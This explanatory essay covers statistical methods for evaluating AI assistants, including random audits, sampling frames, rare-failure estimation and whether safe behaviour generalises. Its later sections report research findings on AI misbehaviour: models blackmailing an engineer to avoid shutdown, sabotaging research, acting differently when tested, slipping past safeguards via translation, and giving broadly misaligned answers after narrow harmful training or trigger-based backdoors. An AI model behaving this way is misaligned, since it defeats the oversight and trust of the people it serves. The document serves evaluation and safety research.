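Brazil used random audits to fight corruption as well as to measure it. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office began choosing municipalities to audit by public lottery, held alongside the national lottery. Municipalities with up to 500,000 inhabitants were eligible. A team of 10 to 15 auditors then spent a week or two in each selected municipality, where they examined accounts and checked whether schools, roads and other projects existed. The office published the reports online and sent them to prosecutors and the police. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

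Some municipalities were randomly selected for audit more than once, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) could compare municipalities facing their first audit with those that had been audited before. Because selection was random, other differences between the two groups should be small. The study used audits from 2006 to 2013 and counted the irregularities that auditors had classed as moderate or severe, such as awarding a contract to the wrong firm.

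Corruption was about 8% lower in places with a past audit. It was also 7.5% lower for each additional neighbouring municipality that had been audited, if local media were present to spread the news. A past audit made legal action, such as a police crackdown or the conviction of a mayor, about 20% more likely. In Avis and colleagues' model, 72% of the fall in corruption comes from mayors' fear of such consequences. This share depends on the model's assumptions, while the 8% comes directly from the lottery.

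The threat of an audit was real even though the chance of selection in any one lottery averaged only 1.3%. Over a mayor's four-year term, that chance rose to between 8.6% and 26.4%, depending on the state, and mayors couldn't predict how many lotteries the government would hold.

The audits did not reduce mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poor storage of medical equipment. Avis and colleagues do not establish why. One plausible reason is that mayors know when they are stealing but may not know when a clerk files papers wrongly. Mismanagement may also carry less risk of prosecution than stealing.

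### Measurement and deterrence for AI developers

Random audits can therefore help in two ways. They measure how common a problem is, and they can deter people from causing it.

An AI developer could get the first benefit without a regulator or penalties. If it chose test topics at random, it would learn roughly how often its assistant fails outside the areas its staff already worry about. It could also use the results to choose later targets, much as Elzayn and colleagues used random tax audits to train their prediction models.

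Deterrence requires much more. In Brazil, outsiders drew the lots, published what they found and passed it to people who could prosecute. A developer whose assistant gets a deadline wrong in a small country faces nothing similar. A fine or bad publicity could serve as the threat, but the developer would also need to be able to change its behaviour in response. The error in the farmer's case looks more like a clerk's filing mistake than a mayor's theft, because nobody at the company knows about it. Fear of an audit can't make staff correct an error they have never heard of, though it could lead them to spend more on looking for errors.

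Deterrence would fit better where a developer does know about a problem and might be tempted to hide it, such as a safeguard that its own tests have shown to be weak. A lottery also makes it harder to prepare for a test. A company that knows evaluators will ask about French tax law can improve those answers alone. If they could ask about any country's tax law, the company has to improve its answers more generally to be confident of doing well.

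### Why there is no list of AI behaviours to draw from

Selecting items at random requires a full list of the items to draw from, which statisticians call a *sampling frame*. The IRS has a file of every tax return, and Brazil's government has a register of municipalities. In both cases each item counts once, and the law sets out what the auditor should check.

Nobody has such a list for an AI assistant, because people can ask it an unlimited number of questions and what it does changes with each new model. It is also uncertain how far one flaw extends, which makes wrong answers hard to count and affects any percentage the lottery produces. If a list has 1,000 behaviours and the assistant gets only one wrong, "time limits in this country's land code", the failure rate is 0.1%. Splitting that entry into 50 separate time limits, all of them wrong, raises the rate to 4.8%, although the assistant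 hasn't changed.

Evaluators can still draw from lists that others made for other purposes. The result then describes that list, and its usefulness depends on how closely the list matches what people do with the assistant.

#### Usage logs

The closest substitute is a record of real conversations. A random draw from it picks each kind of question in proportion to how often people ask it, so the result estimates how often users are exposed to failures. Developers hold these records, but outsiders usually can't see them because they contain private information.

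Public collections of conversations can be badly skewed by language. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public set from a website where people compare chatbots. Of these, 76.3% were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users, and 1.8% were in Chinese, the language of an estimated 19.4%. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. Internet users aren't the same group as chatbot users, so some of the difference may reflect who uses chatbots, but an evaluator who drew from this collection would almost never test those last three languages.

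If an assistant performs badly in a language, speakers of that language may give up or switch to English, and even a complete log won't contain their original questions. A simple random sample will also seldom include small domains. A developer could deal with that by sorting conversations by language and sampling from each group, as the National Research Program does with taxpayers. To cover the missing questions, the developer would need a list that doesn't come from the assistant's existing users.

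#### Official lists of activities

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) took such a list from the American Time Use Survey, which sorts what Americans do all day into 17 categories and 465 specific activities. They paired each of 268 activities with race, gender identity and political ideology, for 804 combinations. For each combination, a language model wrote a situation with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. AI agents playing people from different groups, 20 per group, then chose between the two.

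The team found significant differences between the groups in 506 cases, spread over all 17 categories. In one case, only 25% of the agents playing very conservative people completed the census online, while all the agents in the other ideological groups did. An evaluator without a list to work through would be unlikely to choose the census as a subject, or the visitors' tent at a fishing tournament.

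The method was designed to find cases of bias, not to estimate how common they are, since the model could rewrite a situation up to three times if it showed no difference. The 63% figure is therefore not the share of everyday decisions that are biased. Four tries at the usual 5% threshold could produce up to about 150 false positives among 804 combinations, well below the 506 found. When the team re-ran 306 of the cases on two other models, the groups' choices fell in the same order more than 92% of the time. To estimate a rate, the team would have to draw activities at random, write one situation for each and report every result.

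Alexander and colleagues also asked 500 people which of two cases deserved a review more. Individuals barely agreed with each other, but the cases that ranked significantly higher overall came from 16 of the 17 categories. A case's category explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority. Evaluators who skipped whole categories because they sounded trivial would probably miss some cases that people care about.

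#### Occupations and library subjects

A list of daily activities covers little specialist work. To include more of it, an evaluator could draw from the International Standard Classification of Occupations, in which the International Labour Organization divides the world's jobs into 436 groups. This would bring up professions that few evaluators think of, but the groups are broad. All lawyers fall into one group, for example, so someone would still have to choose the country and the branch of law.

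Library subject headings are much more specific. The Library of Congress maintains hundreds of thousands of them, and a random draw could land on sheep diseases or inheritance customs. But librarians create headings for published works, so the list favours subjects that people write books about, particularly books that an American library collects. The headings also describe topics rather than tasks. An evaluator might draw boundary disputes and still not think to ask how long a farmer has to appeal.

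Evaluators can combine lists to fill some of these gaps. To test legal deadlines, they could randomly draw a UN member state, then one of its official languages, a statute from its law register, and a time limit in that statute. They would probably not draw the farmer's land code. But if the assistant got 40 of 200 randomly chosen deadlines wrong, its developer would know that such errors were common and could look for more, including in countries the lottery missed.

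These lists help an evaluator choose a subject, but they don't specify what to look for in the answer. An evaluator who draws a question about sheep diseases and checks only the facts will not notice if the assistant flatters the farmer or recommends the same brand of medicine every time.

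## How much does a clean test result say about areas it barely sampled?

Evaluators can calculate how much they learn from tests that find no errors. If an assistant gives a faulty reply in a share *p* of cases, one test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of an assistant's replies are faulty, a run of 100 tests will still come back clean 37% of the time, and a run of 299 just under 5% of the time. So after 299 clean tests, an evaluator can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. This means that an assistant with such a rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The probability that this assistant's failure rate is below 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before testing.

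For longer runs, evaluators can use a shortcut called the rule of three. Three divided by the number of clean tests is roughly the highest failure rate they can't rule out, so after 3,000 clean tests the rate could still be about 0.1%.

### When the sample misses a domain

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary traffic, and experts find nothing wrong with any of the replies. By the rule of three, the overall failure rate is probably below 0.03%. But if one prompt in 100,000 concerns the farmer's land law, about 90% of samples this size will contain no prompts about it.

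The assistant could answer every land-law question wrongly and still pass. Those errors would add 0.001 percentage points to the overall failure rate, about a thirtieth of the smallest rate the test can detect. To collect 299 land-law prompts this way, the developer would have to draw about 30 million prompts.

Writing 299 prompts specifically about the domain takes far less work. But doing this for 1,000 domains of the same size would take 299,000 prompts, and people who know each domain would have to check the replies. At half an hour per reply, that is 149,500 hours, or about 84 years of full-time work for one person. Even then, if the assistant failed 1% of the time in all 1,000 domains, about 50 of them would pass by luck. Keeping the chance of even one lucky pass below 5% would take 986 prompts per domain.

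A lower standard requires far fewer prompts. Finding domains where at least one reply in ten is wrong takes 29 prompts per domain, or 29,000 in total. Five correct answers in a row are enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, that an assistant gets a particular appeal deadline wrong half the time. But all five questions have to be about that deadline, and 29 general questions about land law might never mention appeals.

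### The evidential ceiling

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. The answer depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of a clean result if the system is risky divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. The evaluator multiplies the earlier odds that the system is risky by this ratio. A clean result is strong evidence of safety if the ratio is near zero and no evidence if the ratio is 1.

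Suppose a risky system would fail 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05%. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a system passes all of them, the likelihood ratio of risky to acceptable is (0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77, so an evaluator who initially thought the system was 50% likely to be risky should still think it is 44% likely. If the two failure rates were 1% and 0.5%, the ratio would be 0.07, and the same result would lower the probability to about 7%.

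Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, no result argues more strongly for safety than a clean sheet, so the number of prompts sets the ceiling. The table gives the number of independent clean prompts that an evaluator needs, assuming that an acceptable system fails half as often as a risky one. (The 95% row is the simple bound, which doesn't depend on that assumption.)

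| What the evaluator wants | Risky rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Rule out the risky rate at 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a test with no failures cannot halve the odds that a model is risky once the risky rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The land-law fault is this rare in ordinary traffic, where it can affect at most one reply in 100,000.

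The exact position of the line depends on which system the evaluator compares the risky one with and how many prompts they run. The line drops by half if the comparison system never fails. Kaur assumes that running 100,000 prompts is feasible, but a developer with reliable automatic scoring could run millions and push the line lower, though such scoring is hard to achieve for land law.

Of the eight evaluation suites in Kaur's paper, seven have enough prompts for a clean result to rule out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence, although two of the eight don't measure harmful answers directly. None is large enough to rule out a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a system would get through all of AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

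A clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If the failure rate considered risky is 1%, an evaluator running 520 prompts would expect about five failures from a risky system and two or three from an acceptable one. A single failure is therefore mildly reassuring, and a clean result is more reassuring. If the risky rate is 0.1%, a single failure is cause for concern, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result.

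### Why aimed questions beat extra ones

Evaluators can get more evidence from each test by choosing tests that a risky system would fail and an acceptable one would pass. In Kaur's invented example, a red-team campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a risky model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is risky fall to a ninth of what they were. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much for a failure rate of 0.1%.

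A powerful attack can be a poor test if it succeeds almost as often against acceptable models as against risky ones. If the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against risky models and 85% of the time against acceptable ones, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than the single one above. Readers need both rates to interpret a failed attack, so developers who report only how often attacks succeed against risky models leave out necessary information.

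In the farmer's case, an evaluator could ask about the appeal deadline in the local language and check the answer against the land code. If the fault exists, the answer is wrong half the time, and otherwise it is always right, so one correct answer halves the odds that the fault exists. If the evaluator instead draws prompts from ordinary traffic, and the fault affects half of all land-law replies, a faulty reply would turn up once in 200,000 prompts. It would then take about 139,000 clean replies to halve the odds. Asking the single question takes almost no effort, but an evaluator has to think of it.

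To measure how often a test catches a fault, evaluators need a *positive control*, a model they know has the fault. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models for dangerous capabilities but almost never report the catch rate. Even a good catch rate can mislead if the model under test behaves differently when it is being evaluated. Bengio and colleagues report that models more commonly distinguish tests from real use than they used to, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This probably matters less for the wrong deadline, because an assistant that has learned the wrong number will give it in both settings.

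### Prompts that resemble each other

The arithmetic so far assumes that the tests are independent. But benchmark authors often write prompts in families, by rewording a template or changing a few details. A model that handles one prompt in a family well tends to handle the others well too.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average family size and *ρ* is the correlation within families. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 299 prompts give about as much information as 88 independent ones. In the extreme case, an evaluator who reworded the question about the appeal deadline 299 times would test that deadline thoroughly but none of the land code's other time limits.

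Red teams have the same problem. A tester who sends 100 messages, each in response to the last answer, has run one trial, not 100. To get a second trial, someone has to start again without using what the first tester learned.

Published results don't always make the unit clear. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed reference answer. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

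Test prompts may also differ from real ones. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a mostly English collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. A benchmark that imitates attackers can reasonably differ from real queries, since most users are not attacking anything, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to apply the result to ordinary use. All of a system's failures could lie in areas that the test never reaches, so a clean test puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless we have some reason to think that behaviour in one area resembles behaviour in another.

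### Estimating how much is still unseen

Evaluators who do find failures can use them to estimate what they have missed, using a method called *Good–Turing estimation*. Suppose a team has collected 2,000 failures and sorted them into kinds, and 60 of those kinds have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next failure will be of an unseen kind is about 60 in 2,000, or 3%.

The reason is that drawing one more failure and checking whether it matches any of the existing 2,000 is almost the same as removing one of the 2,000 at random and checking it against the other 1,999. The chance that the removed failure has no match is exactly 60 in 2,000, because only the 60 one-off failures have none.

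*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this reasoning to software testing, comparing a tester who looks for new program behaviour with an ecologist who looks for new insect species in a rainforest. One test ran a *fuzzer*, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs, on an image-processing library. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 of the paths it had found through the program had appeared only once. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

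No input had crashed the program. A crash would have counted as a new kind of behaviour, so the same figures were also upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause a crash. A tester who has seen no crashes can therefore still estimate the remaining risk. Böhme tested the method on six programs and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing continued.

#### What counts as a kind

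The 3% is a share of future failures, so it doesn't show how many kinds of failure the team missed. It could consist of one fairly common kind that the team was unlucky not to see, or of hundreds of rare ones. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious those failures are.

The 3% can also include failures from many small domains. Suppose the team found its 2,000 failures by checking 100,000 prompts from ordinary traffic. If one prompt in 100,000 were about land law, and the model answered half of such prompts wrongly, land law would produce only 0.025% of all failures. The 3% could cover 120 such domains.

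Like the failure rate in an audit lottery, the estimate depends on how finely the team sorts failures into kinds. If the team treats failures on each statute as a separate kind, many more failures will be the only one of their kind, and the estimate will rise.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to measure how much of a system's real use consists of situations with too few examples in the data. In one dataset of movements recorded by wearable sensors, adding the sensor's angle and the movement's intensity raised the number of distinct situations from 14 to 78, and the share of use with too few examples rose as well. With still finer categories, about 95% of use fell into situations with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues got a similar figure from diagnosis codes for 275 hospital admissions, and present this as evidence that the method is general.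 But 275 admissions spread over a long list of diagnoses will leave most codes with few cases, so the agreement may be largely due to small samples and fine categories. Their more useful result is that merging categories can only make the share with too few examples look smaller.

Small counts add uncertainty. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) describes Good–Turing estimates as unbiased but extremely variable. If only three kinds of failure have appeared exactly once in a team's tests, finding one more would raise its estimate by about a third.

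#### Domains outside the sample

Two assistants could behave identically in every conversation the team can sample, all of them in English and about medicine, while one answers every land-law question correctly and the other gets them all wrong. The team would see the same 2,000 failures from both, including the same 60 kinds that appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind would be 3% for both. This estimate is sound for English medical conversations, but it doesn't show how the assistants differ on land law.

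Böhme acknowledges the same limit for fuzzers. The statistical claims cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files and its rules for altering them.

Estimates can also go wrong when a search suddenly reaches a lot of new code. Ten minutes into the run on the image library, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme's formula predicted that it would reach 71.7% after five more minutes. It reached 83.3%. The formula assumes that the search continues much as before, but fuzzers adapt to what they find, so a single discovery can lead to a large new part of the program. Nobody can fully check such estimates on real programs, because there is no way to work out in advance how much of the code is reachable. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) therefore proposes testing the estimators on artificial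 programs for which the right answer is known.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A clean reply may have been a near miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to predict failures. For each test question, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply will show the unwanted behaviour. They then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of questions increases.

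In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a bad reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 questions has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep shrinking by about the same proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

| Number of questions | Exponent | Chance of a bad reply to the riskiest question |
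|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | about 1 in 60 |

To make a forecast, the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. They tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, with AI-written questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, including some with only 100 questions, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

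A factor of ten either way is a wide margin, but a developer who has seen no failures may still find it useful to know whether to expect one in a thousand or one in a million. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that is quick to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. They were right in 75% of cases about whether any question would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

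Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by repetition takes a great many replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with *importance sampling*. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its replies, and weight each one to correct for the alteration. If the altered copy writes a certain harmful reply one time in 10, and the original would write it one time in 100,000, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

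Their results also show that short tests can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when given each request once. After 10,000 tries per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%.

Small changes in wording also mattered. A request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of getting a harmful answer from the same model. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword the request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested, and the worst version had a 28% chance. An evaluator could have asked the original question thousands of times and learned almost nothing about the risk from that version.

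Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. They split the rewordings at random, so most of the requests in the 70% closely resembled ones they had already measured. Predicting these is much easier than predicting what happens in another language or another field of law. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters and an AI judge that can recognise a bad reply.

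### Estimating outputs that never appear

Some methods estimate the probability of an output without producing an example of it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods on three very small models. Each method had to estimate how often random text from a given source would lead the model to choose a particular next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The true probabilities, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 model runs, so plain sampling would usually find no examples.

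Some methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that made the model produce the token. Others recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from it, which requires no examples of the model producing the token. Both approaches were more accurate than plain sampling, and the searches were the most accurate. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it could work where a search finds nothing.

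Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same small models and found that the searches often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest events, while the best earlier extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies the probabilities. For example, five steps with a one in ten chance each give a probability of one in 100,000. This method had less bias than the earlier extrapolation method, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method did better depended on the scoring. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the extrapolation method did better, which could suit a developer worried about catastrophe.

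These experiments studied tiny models and single tokens, so they are far from predicting bad legal advice. Researchers have begun to check extrapolated failure rates for fine-tuned models against direct counts. In one check, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports eight failures in 100,000 attempts. Even this direct count gives only a rough estimate, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5 to 16 in 100,000.

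### When a forecast misses a whole domain

Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and real questions come from the same source. They suggest that developers could draw test questions from past conversations or a small trial release, but warn that people may use a new model in new ways.

A forecast can fail even when the test questions come from the right source, because a small domain may be missing from the sample by chance. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) works through this case mathematically. If a test sample contains nothing from a rare group of cases, the forecast rests entirely on the common ones, and it will be too low whenever the rare group contains something worse. If one question in 100,000 concerns land law, a test of 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of containing none, but a release that handles a million questions will receive about ten. Extrapolating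 from the other subjects cannot reveal that the assistant has learned the wrong country's deadline.

Larger samples of real conversations help somewhat. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 to test forecasts of how often new models would misbehave. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, traffic from other companies' software and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so its estimates apply best to the conversations that remained. If one in 100,000 of those were about land law, the whole collection would contain only about 13 of them.

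## Does good behaviour in tested areas carry over to untested ones?

Evaluators arguably don't need to test every domain. An assistant's answers about medicine, land law and wedding speeches all come from one trained model, so if it is honest in the subjects evaluators have tested, it may well be honest in the rest.

If good behaviour does carry over, evaluators need far less testing. For a fault that would appear equally often in every domain, 299 prompts without a failure, drawn from any mixture of 1,000 domains, could rule out a 1% failure rate in all of them. Testing each domain separately would take 299,000 prompts.

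Good behaviour in tested areas is evidence about untested ones only if behaviour in both has a shared cause and the test measures that cause. A baker who finds no salt in one loaf can infer that the whole batch has none, because every loaf came from the same dough. A burnt loaf is weaker evidence about the others, because they were elsewhere in the oven. An AI model may likewise pass an honesty test because it has a general tendency not to deceive people, or because it has learned how to respond to that kind of question. Only the general tendency would give evaluators reason to expect honesty in areas they haven't tested.

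### Training that carried over

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's older models, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They measured how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of staged situation, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

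| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

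The advice examples looked quite different from the test. In one, a security specialist at an electricity grid asks whether automatic defences should be freer to act without a person's approval. The user has to make the decision, and the AI only discusses it. Yet training on these examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test.

The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

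The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated audit. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

This is good evidence that training can carry over from giving advice to taking action. It is weaker evidence about problems nobody has thought of, because the researchers built the advice examples around a known problem. They described the behaviour that worried them, an AI's willingness to take extreme action for its own interests, and had a model derive principles and scenarios from that description. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

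AI systems that do alignment research have produced similar results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had such systems develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the systems had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each method targeted a failure that already had public benchmarks, so the experiment mostly shows carry-over between different tests of a known failure.

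### Training that stayed narrow

Training on examples that resembled the test could cut the misbehaviour rate to about 1%, but it did not improve results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere. Anthropic had used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models also differ in other ways.

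The original blackmail problem probably arose because the models' good behaviour in chat did not carry over to tasks where they acted as agents. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its examples of good behaviour were ordinary conversations, without the software tools that let an AI act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training was enough for chat but not for work as an agent. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the model had no need to use the tools.

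In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A legal-aid charity that builds a chatbot on someone else's model will probably rename it. The experiment is a reason to test the charity's version as well as the developer's, though it doesn't show that a new name would make ordinary legal answers worse.

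Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models and wants to predict how training will affect their behaviour. The remark is an informed judgement in a post about research plans, so it deserves less weight than an experiment. But Anthropic would benefit from being able to claim the opposite.

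These findings are compatible because carry-over depends on what the training taught the model, which a test score alone doesn't reveal. A 1% misbehaviour rate is encouraging if the developer trained on something quite different from the test, but much less so if the developer trained on thousands of similar cases. Outside evaluators need to know what was in the training data before they can generalise from a good score.

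### Carry-over between languages

Translated requests were already getting past GPT-4's safeguards in 2023, and recent research still finds that safety training carries over unevenly between languages.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* found that training a model in English did not ensure safe behaviour in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. A good result in Polish is therefore stronger evidence of safe behaviour in Czech than in an unrelated language.

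A possible explanation comes from *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which compared the internal activity that harmful requests produce in a model. Within one language, directly translated requests and culturally adapted ones produced similar patterns, but both were at most weakly connected to the patterns linked with safety in English. If those English patterns help a model recognise harm, a cause of its safe behaviour in English may be largely missing in the other languages. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the weak connection causes unsafe answers.

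Both papers are about harmful requests, so they don't show whether an assistant that is honest in English is also honest in the farmer's language. But their results suggest that it is risky to assume so.

### Bad behaviour carries over too

Researchers have also found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect they call *emergent misalignment*.

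Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks. In every example, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The trained model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as claiming that AIs should enslave humans and suggesting that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

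When the user in the examples asked for insecure code, say for teaching, the same code did not have a similar effect, so the code alone doesn't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the change depends on the intent the examples imply. A model that learns to harm unsuspecting users may be learning to play a malicious character, which then appears in other conversations.

Later experiments support the idea of a shared cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity shared by four unrelated domains. Blocking the pattern during the harmful training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful training produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour.

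#### When a wide effect makes a fault easier to find

A fault that spreads can show up in tests unrelated to its origin. If 20% of a model's answers to general questions are misaligned, an evaluator who collects 20 independent answers has only about a 1% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and could notice the problem without suspecting the model's code.

The evaluator does have to ask the right kind of question. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a standard test of refusals could miss the problem. Misalignment was also stronger when a question was formatted like the training examples, and asking for answers as Python code revealed it in some models that had seemed unaffected. Betley and colleagues could also train a model to misbehave only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word.

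Different kinds of bad behaviour also do not all increase together. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They also asked the models the eight general questions that researchers often use to detect emergent misalignment. Scores on those questions were a good guide to the overall size of the change but not to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores, 68% differed substantially on at least one behaviour.

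A score of zero could also be misleading. After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged 0.00 on the general questions, although discrimination had increased. Training on a set of bad mathematics answers also gave a score of 0.00, but deception rose by 31% of the distance between its original rate and 100%. With an increase of that size, a model that had deceived people in 60% of test cases would do so in about 72%.

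It is unclear how easily current models develop this problem. Betley and colleagues found it most clearly in the most capable models they tested, while Domingues and colleagues found the smallest effects in the two newest of the eight they tested. One of those two hardly changed, perhaps because the training method affected only part of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, and AI systems judged the answers, so small differences between models may not mean much.

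In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the damage was broad but uneven. They could partly predict which questions would get bad answers by examining the model's internal activity on those questions before the harmful training. If that works for other faults, it could help evaluators decide where to look.

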